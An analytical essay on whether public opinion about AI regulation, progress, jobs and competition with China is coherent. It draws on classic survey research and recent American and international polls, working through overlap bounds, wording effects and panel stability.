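# Are public preferences about AI risks and benefits coherent?

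## What coherent preferences about AI would look like

Pollsters have asked people, mostly in North America and Europe, for about a decade what they think of artificial intelligence (AI), what they expect from it and what they want governments to do about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of some 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, the oldest from 2014. Such surveys tend to find majorities for four goals: regulation for safety, continued AI progress, protection of jobs, and a national lead over rivals (usually China) in developing AI. It is harder to find out whether the public can have all four at once and, if not, what it would give up.

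The polls reflect a dispute over how strictly governments should regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Supporters of regulation cite catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because someone misuses it (to make a biological weapon, for example) or because a system acts against its makers' intentions. They argue that companies in a race have too little reason to slow down for safety, so the law should impose mandatory standards, meaning safety and security measures that every developer of the most advanced models must take. Opponents argue that delaying a capable model by a year also delays the medicines and economic growth it might have brought, and that rules that bind American companies but not Chinese ones could give China the lead. In the United States, many opponents also favour preemption, a federal law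 or order that bars the states from regulating AI themselves. Someone who fears for their job may want slower adoption of AI however safe it is, and may not be satisfied by either side.

Advocates of mandatory AI standards can cite polls in which majorities support regulation, and opponents can cite polls in which majorities want to stay ahead of China. Both may be quoting accurate figures. If people's preferences are coherent, politicians can learn which goal people would give up first and act on that. Otherwise, which side gets a majority depends on how the question is worded.

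### Why wanting all four goals is no contradiction

A person can want a large flat and a low rent without being confused. These wishes conflict only if no available flat offers both, and even then the sensible response is to choose a flat, which doesn't require giving up either wish. Similarly, political goals conflict when no available policy achieves them together.

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), a study of American voters that still frames research in the field, gives the standard example of preferences that cannot all be satisfied. Nobody can consistently want government to spend more, collect less revenue and improve its budget balance at the same time, because spending more and collecting less make the balance worse.

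No such identity links the four AI goals. A safety test might delay a new model by a week or by a year, depending on the test, and experts disagree about how long the delay would be. Someone who wants strict testing and fast progress may believe that testing causes little delay. Their preferences are coherent even if that belief is wrong. Someone could even think that strict testing helps progress, because one serious accident would do more to halt it than any regulator. Other pairs of goals conflict more clearly. A law that forbids companies to replace staff with AI protects jobs by giving up some of what the technology could do.

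Coherent preferences rank the available options consistently and do not change with irrelevant features of the question. Each option includes its costs, so a list of wishes cannot show whether someone's preferences are coherent. People can meet this minimal standard whether they would close every AI laboratory or free them all from rules, and even if they have their facts wrong.

### Five things that look like incoherence

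A radiographer may hope that AI will find tumours earlier and fear that it will take over her work. If asked for her general view of AI, she might reasonably give a hopeful answer or a fearful one. Her ambivalence is coherent because AI may well do both, and mixed feelings about a technology with so many uses are less odd than a single feeling would be.

Supporting a goal when no trade-off is mentioned isn't incoherent either. Most people will agree that AI should be safer, much as they would agree that bread should be cheaper. Any fault lies in the question, which doesn't say what they would have to give up. Trade-off questions state this directly, while conjoint experiments address the problem by having respondents compare proposals whose features vary at random. Respondents' reasoning fails only if they know what a benefit would require them to give up, still demand it, and reject every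 possible sacrifice as well as the option of going without the benefit.

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option, because whichever one she holds, she would rather have another. A trader could charge her a small fee for each swap and keep her trading indefinitely. This is a real failure of reasoning, except when people don't care which of the three they get, since they may answer at random and give a circular ranking by accident.

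Whether it is incoherent for answers to change with a question's wording depends on whether the wording changed what was being asked. *Welfare by Any Other Name* reports that in 1985 about 65 percent of American respondents favoured more assistance for the poor, while about 19 percent favoured more for welfare. The word "welfare" may have stirred a prejudice, or it may have brought to mind particular programmes that a person could dislike while still wishing the poor well. "Pausing" AI and "slowing" it are also different proposals, so it is reasonable for respondents to treat them differently. A respondent who withdraws her support for a rule after hearing that it might help China is responding to a new reason. Answers are clearly incoherent when they change because of something irrelevant, such as which of two options the interviewer reads out first.

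Last, the same person may answer the same question differently in May and in June, even though nothing happened in between to explain the change. This is hard to call bad reasoning, because the person may not have reasoned about the question at all. They may have no opinion, have a settled opinion but find the question vague, or hold two conflicting thoughts and voice a different one each time. Political scientists have argued over these explanations since the 1960s.

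### Three tests, with invented numbers

When polls report a majority for each of several goals, readers often conclude that "the public" wants all of them. How many actual people must that be? Take 100 respondents, of whom 90 favour regulation for safety, 85 continued progress, 80 protection of jobs and 75 the national lead. Then 10, 15, 20 and 25 people respectively fail to favour each goal. Even if no one appears in two of those groups, they contain only 70 people. At least 30 must therefore favour all four. At most 75 can, because only 75 favour the national lead. In general, if shares p₁ to pₖ favour k goals, then

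p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1) ≤ share favouring all k ≤ the smallest of the shares.

The lower bound weakens quickly as the number of goals grows. If 70 percent of people favour each of the four goals, the shares sum to 280 percent. The formula subtracts 300, so possibly nobody favours all four. The average share must exceed 75 percent for the bound to prove that anyone holds all four goals, compared with 50 percent for two goals.

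Suppose three voters consider Converse's budget. One wants more services, higher taxes and a smaller deficit. Another wants fewer services, lower taxes and a smaller deficit. The third wants more services and lower taxes, and accepts a larger deficit. Each position is consistent. But two of the three want more services, two want lower taxes and two want a smaller deficit, so a pollster who asked about each separately would report that the public wants the impossible. The lower bound on the share who want all three is 67 + 67 + 67 − 200, or roughly zero, and in fact none of these voters do. To learn more than the bound shows, a researcher needs each respondent's answers to every question.

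The transitivity test applies to individuals. A respondent sees three policies two at a time and picks one from each pair. She fails if, for example, she prefers mandatory standards to voluntary pledges, voluntary pledges to no rules, and no rules to mandatory standards. Passing proves little with only three options, because six of the eight possible patterns of answers are transitive, so someone answering at random would pass 75 percent of the time. That chance falls to 37.5 percent with four options (24 of 64 patterns) and about 12 percent with five. A serious test therefore needs at least four or five options and a comparison of the pass rate with the rate expected by chance.

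A majority's preferences can be incoherent even if every citizen's are coherent, as the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose a legislature has time for only one of three bills: mandatory standards, a retraining fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI, or faster permits for data centres. Three voters rank the bills.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
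|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Standards | Retraining | Permits |
| Ben | Retraining | Permits | Standards |
| Cleo | Permits | Standards | Retraining |

Ana and Cleo prefer standards to retraining, Ana and Ben prefer retraining to permits, and Ben and Cleo prefer permits to standards. Each bill loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no majority winner, an option that beats all the others in pairwise votes. The result then depends on the order of voting, and the chair can get any of the three bills passed by choosing that order. If standards face retraining first and the winner then faces permits, permits pass. If retraining faces permits first and the winner then faces standards, standards pass.

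The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that such a cycle cannot arise if all the options lie along one line, such as from strict to lax, and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. A dispute only about how much to regulate AI would therefore probably have a majority winner. With four conflicting goals, a cycle is possible but not necessarily likely.

### What earlier research led people to expect

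Polls about AI are subject to a long-running debate over whether the public has preferences to measure at all. Converse began the debate by asking how far one belief constrains another, meaning how well an observer who knows a person's view on one issue can predict their view on another. Politicians' views could be predicted quite well this way, but voters' views hardly could. Sometimes voters' views were related in the opposite way to what an observer would expect. For example, Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes.

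Low constraint among people's opinions is weaker evidence of incoherence than it may seem. Converse thought that most packages of political opinion come more from social habit than from logic, and gave the Shakers as an example. This celibate, plain-dressing sect loved labour-saving devices and built an early washing machine, which surprised visitors who knew the Amish and expected the Shakers to avoid machines too. A voter who wants both strict AI rules and subsidies for AI companies may just be combining positions that no party offers together.

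The more damaging evidence came from a panel survey, in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive rounds, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse guessed that the figure for members of Congress would have been 90%. If opinions had been drifting gradually, first-round answers should have predicted last-round answers less well than middle-round answers did, but they predicted them equally well. Converse concluded that the public contained a hard core whose opinions never changed and a remainder who answered at random because they had no opinion. Later writers call such answers "non-attitudes".

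If a share s of people never change their answer and everyone else picks one of two sides at random each time, then a share s + (1 − s)/2 will take the same side twice. If 65 percent do so, s is about 30 percent. On whether government or private business should handle matters like housing and electric power, Converse found that this model fitted almost perfectly and that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had genuinely changed their minds. People who had shown unprompted concern about an issue gave much more stable answers to questions about it.

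Like the issue of electric power in 1960, rules for advanced AI are technical, remote from daily life, and seldom discussed. A reader of Converse would therefore expect mostly random answers to questions about them. But if 70 percent of respondents answered at random and split evenly, support for a proposal could not exceed 65 percent (the 30 percent with real opinions plus half of the rest). A larger majority could mean that more people have real views, or that people with no opinion prefer saying yes to saying no.

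Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to vague questions. If people have fixed attitudes but the question is vague, their answers will vary randomly around those attitudes, and will differ as much after two years as after four. Converse had read this pattern as a sign of non-attitudes. When Achen estimated and corrected for the vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study disappeared. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, reached a similar result by averaging many questions on one broad subject, such as government's role in the economy, so that the errors in single questions cancelled out.

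Averaging is a flawed test because it removes randomness in the opinions themselves as well as randomness caused by vague questions. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tried to separate the two. If vague questions were to blame, averaged answers should be about equally stable for everybody. Using an American panel that ran from 1972 to 1976, they averaged each person's answers to four economic questions and grouped respondents by whether they knew which presidential candidate was further left on each one. The correlation between people's positions in the two years was 0.88 among those who knew all four and 0.36 among those who knew none, where 1 would be a perfect match. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, mainly those who know their party's position and agree with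 it. On a new issue, people can learn little about where the parties stand until the parties take clear and opposing sides.

Researchers still disagree about how coherent public opinion is. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which uses panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, calls the public's supposed instability and incoherence "both overstated and outdated". Coppock and Green (2022) accept that simple correlations may understate how closely people's opinions are related, but still judge that ordinary voters' views in different policy areas are only weakly related. Stability may also be the wrong thing to look for. Dias points out that almost nobody has checked whether stable opinions are more principled; some voters who hold them may only be repeating their party's line.

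*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes three axioms. First, most people hold opposing "considerations", or reasons to favour one side, on most issues. Second, when asked a question, they average the considerations in mind at that moment. Third, which considerations are in mind depends partly on chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to be among them. The theory rejects both the view that people answer at random and the view that they have a hidden fixed attitude.

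The theory explains the results of a Cold War experiment. When asked only about communist reporters, 37 percent of Americans would let them into the United States. The figure was 73 percent when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, because that question made people think about fairness. Neither answer is obviously mistaken, since reciprocity is a good reason to let the reporters in.

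To see the considerations directly, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study in which interviewers questioned 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Half the respondents answered and then said what had gone through their minds, while the other half had to think aloud before answering. Depending on the issue, 36 to 48 percent of the first group showed some ambivalence, compared with roughly three quarters of the second. One respondent, a teacher, demanded more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and never mentioned schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview and was probably unaware that the two answers conflicted.

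People like the teacher are hard to distinguish from Converse's coin-tossers. Suppose four in five of each person's considerations favor the same side of an issue, and each person answers from a single consideration drawn at random. They would take the same side twice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), very close to thirteen in twenty. Yet every one of them leans clearly one way, and a poll that found 80 percent support would describe them fairly well. This reading is more hopeful for AI policy because the balance of reasons behind people's answers can still be real even when individual answers vary. But it also means that campaigners can move the result by bringing the right consideration to mind.

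The theory predicts that people who stop and think will give steadier answers, because hasty answers rest on too few considerations, but this prediction failed. Among the less politically informed, those who had stopped to think gave less stable answers from May to June, although a difference in how the two groups could decline to answer may explain part of this. Zaller later regretted a larger omission from the 1992 book that developed the theory: opinions that political leaders did not shape and cannot easily change, such as hatred of taxes or fear of communism. It is an open question whether fear of AI is such an opinion.

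Budget surveys offer the nearest precedent for the four AI goals. After the Californian tax revolt of the late 1970s, David Sears and Jack Citrin found that large majorities in the state wanted lower taxes and less spending, while equally large majorities wanted more services in most areas, according to *Will They Ever Stop Hating Taxes* in *Democracy*. *The "More for Less" Paradox* (Welch, 1985) tested whether people with such views expected something for nothing. It used a survey of more than 900 households in a Midwestern state in early 1983, which also wanted more services and lower taxes. Respondents saw no contradiction because they thought government could pay for services by moving money from elsewhere or charging users fees. Support for this explanation was moderate, but enough for Welch to conclude that fewer people wanted something for nothing than it seemed.

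That moves the problem from people's preferences to their beliefs about costs, which can be wrong. Winter and Mouritzen (2001), in the Danish article *Hvorfor folk ønsker at nyde uden at yde* (roughly, "why people want to enjoy without paying"), found that citizens underestimate what public services cost and ask for more of them as a result. In a Norwegian survey reported in *Why some want something for nothing*, people who had low incomes or drew benefits were more likely to want a bigger welfare state and less inclined to support the taxes for it. This suggests self-interest, and the combination is coherent for someone who expects others to pay.

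Kull, Fehsenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Americans on the FY 2020 Federal Budget*, offered the simpler explanation that pollsters ask about taxes, spending and the deficit separately, so people never have to reconcile their preferences. Their organisation, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, instead has respondents draw up a whole budget. In the June 2025 version, described in the Program's *The Federal Budget*, respondents could change 32 lines of spending while the screen showed the deficit, which began at $1.9 trillion and changed with every choice. According to the Program's *National Survey Finds Americans Favor a Federal Budget Completely Different*, the changes that majorities made cut the deficit by $703 billion, with more than 90 percent of the reduction coming from higher taxes. Respondents had also read background information and arguments for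 both sides, so seeing the effect on the deficit may not fully explain their choices.

Hansen (1998), *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance*, came closest to a formal test of coherence. It used purpose-designed questions to examine whether Americans' preferences over deficits, taxes and spending were complete, consistent and coherent, and found them "remarkably well structured", with a heavy bias towards leaving policy as it was. A voter who rejects higher taxes, lower spending and a larger deficit in turn may prefer the current budget to all three changes, even though she can seem to be refusing any trade-off.

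Neither remedy applies neatly to AI. Pollsters can't put a bubble beside a question on mandatory standards to show the months of progress lost or the lives saved, because nobody knows those numbers. "Leave things as they are" has no clear meaning for a technology that changes every few months regardless of the law.

### Panels and sampling error

All of this evidence depends on who answers. A probability panel starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population, usually postal addresses. The polling company picks addresses at random, invites the people who live there, often lends a device or internet access to those who have none, and later picks members at random for each survey. Many people decline, but every household on the list had a known chance of being invited. An opt-in panel, which is much cheaper, consists of volunteers who signed up through websites or apps, usually for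 small rewards. The pollster fills quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region, then gives more weight to the answers of groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Weighting can correct the share of pensioners, but not whatever makes pensioners who join online panels different from those who don't. That difference may matter for surveys about AI, since people who understand more about the technology are often more optimistic about it, as Dreksler and colleagues note.

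Sampling error comes from questioning some people instead of everyone. With a random sample of n people and a true share p, the estimate will fall within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the truth in 95 samples out of 100. For 1,000 people and an even split, that is 3.1 percentage points either way, or slightly more after weighting. Experiments need larger samples than simple polls. In a split-sample test, where random groups get different wordings of one question, two halves of 500 people can differ by 6 points through chance alone.

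The margin of error formula assumes random selection, which opt-in panels lack, but researchers who use these panels commonly report a margin of error anyway. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), for instance, recruited respondents for a budget questionnaire through Cint, Dynata, Prodege and other opt-in suppliers and reported a confidence interval of plus or minus 4 points. That figure is right for a random sample of about 600 people, but for volunteers it leaves out the error that comes from who volunteers.

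Opt-in samples are least reliable for estimating levels of opinion, such as the share of Americans who want mandatory standards. They are more reliable for measuring the effects of question wording, because volunteers are randomly assigned to one version or the other and the two groups start out alike. In tests of consistency, volunteers who rush through the survey to collect the reward give circular rankings and change their answers at random. Researchers who don't screen them out will mistake careless answers for incoherent preferences.

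Few studies of attitudes toward AI use Converse's method of asking the same people the same question years apart. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. A tracking poll that draws new respondents each time would not substitute for this method, because it can show that support stayed at 70 percent but not whether the same people were still supporters.

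## Polls that ask about each goal separately

Most polls about AI have people rate one goal at a time, with no limit on how many they can call important. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran such a poll in late September 2026 with 2,140 American adults from a probability panel. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right.

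AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritise in its approach to AI. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Fortune's reprint of the AP story, reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, workers and innovation, but Republicans rated competing with China as more important than Democrats did.

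Clear majorities rate only two of the four goals "very important". Human control is also a less specific goal than regulation for safety, because it describes an outcome. Someone could want that outcome and trust the companies to deliver it without a law.

### How many people want all four

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *Terminator*. He evidently has both jobs and human control in mind. The overlap bound gives the minimum share of people who must also hold more than one goal. The calculation here uses 80 percent each for human control and worker protection, 50 percent for innovation, and 47 percent for competing with China, which is a guess at "slightly fewer".

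| Goals rated highly important | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and worker protection | 60% | 80% |
| Human control and innovation | 30% | 50% |
| Human control and competing with China | 27% | 47% |
| Human control, worker protection and innovation | 10% | 50% |
| Innovation and competing with China | 0% | 47% |
| All four | 0% | 47% |

Rounding and sampling error could move these figures by several points, so the 10 percent could be close to zero. An error of that size matters less for the 30 percent. At least about three in ten adults want the government to give high priority to both human control and innovation, the two goals most often presented as conflicting in arguments over mandatory standards.

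The published shares don't show that anyone holds all four goals, because they add up to 257 percent and would have to exceed 300 percent to guarantee it. If people's answers to the four questions were unrelated, about 15 percent would hold all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.47). The true share is probably higher, because some people call almost everything very important, but it would be lower if the people keenest on innovation cared least about workers.

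By the same arithmetic, at least 14 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast and want the government to make innovation a high priority. They might want AI to find new drugs quickly but want companies to take longer before releasing new chatbots.

Only respondent-level data could replace these bounds with a count. Labow breaks the answers down only by party, which doesn't help much because the bound is just as loose within a party. Two other pollsters also report what people who are hopeful about AI think of regulating it.

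### Regulation among people who like AI

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026, and nearly all of them again in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the first round, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in the second 68 percent did, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 8 percent said "too much" each time. In the first round, 57 percent of all respondents expected AI to be good for medical research, so at least 22 percent of adults expected medical benefits and thought there was too little regulation.

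Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) also includes some analysis of individual answers from the spring round. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83 percent said the government had done too little. Among the 7 percent of adults who expected it to be very positive, 43 percent still said the government had done too little, while slightly more than half thought the current amount of regulation was about right.

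The people in between may matter more because there are so many of them. About a third of adults expected AI to do the country as much good as harm, and 57 percent of them said "too little". So about 18 percent of all adults had mixed feelings about AI and clearly wanted more regulation. This figure is a count, not a bound.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found much the same in October. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Among frequent users of AI, 62 percent wanted more, as did 57 percent of people who said they love the technology. In Annenberg's summer poll, a similar share of heavy users, 63 percent, said "too little." Liking AI seems to reduce demand for regulation somewhat, but most people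 who like it still want more.

Many people also expect both great and troubling things from AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 66 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will let humanity go beyond its current limits, and 59 percent agreed that it will cross lines nobody should cross. If the same people answered both questions, at least 25 percent agreed with both statements. A habit of agreeing with any statement in a survey can't fully explain these answers, because only 40 percent agreed that AI will let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

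Neither Annenberg nor Navigator specified what the extra regulation would cover. In Annenberg's poll, 69 percent of respondents thought AI would be bad for privacy and data security, 61 percent for children's safety online and 58 percent for jobs. Someone who wants an age limit for chatbots and someone who wants companies to test whether their models can help build a biological weapon would both answer "too little". Politicians who work on catastrophic risk therefore can't assume that all of the 68 percent support their particular laws.

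Annenberg's survey also questioned 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, which research on AI attitudes has mostly not done. Between the two rounds, their expectations of AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64, and their reports of how often they used AI correlated at 0.66. People were about as consistent in their expectations as in describing their own habits, though some may have changed their habits between rounds.

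If only 30 percent of people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random, as Converse's model implied for a typical question, the correlation on a two-sided question would be about 0.3. The correlation of 0.64 is therefore evidence against the idea that most people have no view of AI at all. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Converse's respondents had longer to forget their answers (two years), and because the 0.64 comes from only 1,089 people, presumably those who gave an opinion both times. Annenberg didn't publish a correlation for the question about regulation.

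Opinions on local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were a little less stable, with a correlation of 0.55. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between the rounds, and it rose just as much among people who answered both times, so some people clearly did change their minds.

People were much less sure which level of government should lead on regulation. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent the states, but 33 percent were not sure. Only 1 percent had been unsure whether the government had done too little. Part of that gap may come from how visibly each question offered "not sure" as an answer. Still, a third of the public was undecided on the central question in the preemption debate.

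### Safety standards and human survival

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, asked more directly about catastrophic risk. Quinnipiac published it on 30 September, after a run of warnings about AI agents going rogue. It found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

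Quinnipiac then asked whether AI developers should be required to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and Americans supported this by 86 percent to 9. The question poses only a mild trade-off, because it doesn't specify how long the delay might be or what it might mean for patients or for competition with China. Someone who pictures a delay of a month could therefore give the same answer as someone who would accept ten years.

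The word "independent" probably helped as well. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent picked independent experts from outside government and the industry, and 33 percent picked a new federal agency. Even allowing for these effects, a margin of more than nine to one is hard to explain by wording alone. Gallup has also found that Americans prefer to keep safety rules even if development slows.

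Some people who supported the standards also expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 34 percent of adults expected this, so at least 20 percent must have held both views.

Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The combined 77 percent is higher than the 64 percent who told AP-NORC in the same month that AI was developing too fast, but the questions differ enough to explain the gap. AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace, and only one of its three answers was that AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and gave safety as a reason to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI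 development but not stop it.

### Six countries

These polls cover only the United States. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) compares the United States with Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands and South Africa. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, surveyed 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 online in April 2025, using quotas to match each country's population.

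In all six countries, respondents tended to disagree that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, but wanted regulation to cover only high-risk systems. One straightforward way to want both safety and progress is to favor strict rules for dangerous systems and freedom for the rest. However, AlgoSoc adds that many people were ambivalent about these questions.

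AlgoSoc also asked people to choose the three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being came next in four countries, ahead of national security, but the Danes and the Dutch reversed that order. Innovation drew a notable share of choices in Japan, South Africa and the United States, but AlgoSoc concludes that respondents considered it less important than human rights and economic well-being.

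That conclusion may be too strong, because people who are asked what regulation should protect will naturally think of things that AI threatens, and few would think of innovation as one of them. A respondent could care a lot about progress in AI and still not choose it. AlgoSoc's list also had no equivalent of the national lead. National security is different, since a small country can want to be safe without any hope of being first.

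### Why the national lead looks popular in one survey and not in another

In the spring of 2025, the think tank RAND asked 2,000 Americans about U.S. leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) presents the result as a "resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win the AI race. Just over a year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that only 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important. An advocate could quote either result accurately, but the two give opposite impressions of public opinion.

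| | RAND | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents rated | Importance of the US being world leader in AI development and use | Importance of the US being the world's leader in developing AI |
| Scale | 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to US national interest) | Verbal, from "extremely" to "not at all" important |
| Date | Spring 2025 | 22–28 June 2026 |
| Sample | 2,000 adults, American Life Panel | 3,488 adults, American Trends Panel |
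| Headline figure | 72% at 6 or higher | 43% extremely or very important |

Most of the gap comes from which answers each figure counts. RAND's 72 percent includes everyone who answered above the midpoint of the scale, even those who gave a 6. Pew's 43 percent leaves out the 34 percent who called American leadership "somewhat" important. Including them raises Pew's figure to 77 percent, slightly above RAND's. Similarly, counting only the RAND respondents who gave a 9 (7 percent) or a 10 (37 percent) lowers RAND's figure to 44 percent, close to Pew's 43 percent.

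Nobody knows which number on RAND's scale corresponds to "very important". If it is 8, RAND's figure would be about 56 percent, and support would seem to have fallen by the time of Pew's survey. The wording could also matter a little, because RAND asked about using AI as well as developing it, and described the top of its scale in terms of the national interest, which may have made people think of security. The samples probably don't explain much, because both organisations used standing panels meant to represent all American adults. Support may really have fallen between 2025 and 2026, but these two surveys aren't enough to establish that.

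AP-NORC found that slightly under half of adults give high importance to competing with China, which is close to Pew's result. Together, the polls suggest that roughly three quarters of Americans attach some importance to the national lead and fewer than half attach a lot. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 or over called the lead extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30, and the share was 20 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

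Even so, some people must want both more regulation and the lead. The overlap bound applies to shares of a population, so it can combine figures from two polls, though their errors add up. Annenberg's 68 percent who said "too little" in the summer and Pew's 43 percent imply that at least 11 percent of adults held both views. Although support for the lead is higher among Republicans and support for regulation is higher among Democrats, the minimum is about the same in each party, at 12 percent of Republicans and 14 percent of Democrats.

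It is less clear what people mean by a lead. Only 12 percent of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third were not sure. For many people, then, "staying ahead" would mean catching up. When Annenberg asked how AI would affect American competition with China, 43 percent said negatively and 5 percent positively. Those who said negatively may have meant that America would fall behind or that relations would turn hostile.

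RAND found a hint that people want a national lead in AI partly because they want progress. People who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND allowed for age, sex and education. They were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND takes this as a sign that many of them care more about seizing the technology's opportunities than about beating a rival. If so, an agreement in which both countries slowed down would remove only some of the support for the national lead.

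### What ratings leave out

Two respondents could both rate human control and innovation as "very important" even if one would accept a two-year delay to every new model for better tests and the other would not accept a week. AP-NORC would record the same answers for both, although they would vote in opposite ways on almost any bill about testing.

A finer scale would help only a little. AP-NORC's respondents rated at least six priorities, so anyone who used just the top two answers must have given three or more of them the same rating. Respondents can also call a fifth goal "extremely important" without lowering their ratings of the other four.

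Ratings also can't reveal circular preferences, so finding none in these polls is not evidence that people don't have them. If a person gives one policy a 9, another a 7 and a third a 4, the ratings put the policies in a fixed order. But the same person, offered the policies two at a time, might still choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

In Navigator's October survey, a majority of Americans were concerned about each possible harm from AI on a list that ranged from cyberattacks to higher energy bills. When they could pick only two concerns, 44 percent chose safety and security, a category that included scams and dangerous weapons as well as threats to humanity. Effects on the economy and on society followed with 35 percent each. But limiting the number of answers still doesn't make people trade one goal against another, because someone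 who picks cyberattacks doesn't have to accept job losses in exchange for preventing them.

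## How answers change with wording, arguments and discussion

Two large polls in 2025 seemed to conflict on whether Americans like AI. In a poll by Ipsos, 42 percent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 41 percent disagreed. In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. If answers can differ this much between two questions, people may have no settled view for a trade-off question to measure.

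### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Both results can be right, because people can believe that something's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and still be more worried than excited about it, as a patient who agrees to heart surgery might be. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 32 percent of Americans see more benefits than drawbacks in AI without being mainly excited about it (the 42 percent who see more benefits minus the 10 percent who are mainly excited). Ipsos also let people report mixed feelings by asking about excitement and nervousness separately, while Pew had people weigh one feeling against the other. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 53 percent of people across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey said AI products made them excited, and 52 percent said they made them nervous.

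Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* offers another explanation, that people were judging different things. Second Raven asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question on 30 October 2025, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of chatbots such as ChatGPT, but some had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. About 64 percent had considered only what AI does for individuals, such as saving time at work. They said benefits outweigh drawbacks by 62 percent to 10. The other 36 percent had also considered society, including lost jobs, privacy and who collects the profits, and they leaned the other way, by 39 percent to 31.

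Someone can give different answers to "Is this tool useful to me?" and "Is this technology good for the country?" without contradicting herself, even if a pollster used the same words for both. Answers also varied when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about specific uses. Most Americans expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 24 percent expected it to be good for government effectiveness and 19 percent for the economy. When a question is about "AI" in general, each respondent has to decide which of these to think about.

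Second Raven's evidence for this is suggestive but weak. Only about 180 people were in the group that considered society, so each of its percentages could be off by 7 points. The gap between 62 and 31 percent is much too large to be chance, but people weren't assigned to the groups at random. People who already disliked AI may have given social reasons when the interviewer asked them to explain themselves. To find out whether the dislike or the social reasons came first, a researcher would have to ask a random half of the sample to think about their own use and the other half to think about society.

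The follow-up also reproduced the Ipsos result less closely than Second Raven suggests. In the follow-up, 50 percent of respondents agreed and 20 percent disagreed, whereas Ipsos had found 42 percent and 41 percent. Second Raven didn't ask these respondents Pew's question, so its explanation of why the Ipsos and Pew polls differ remains a plausible guess.

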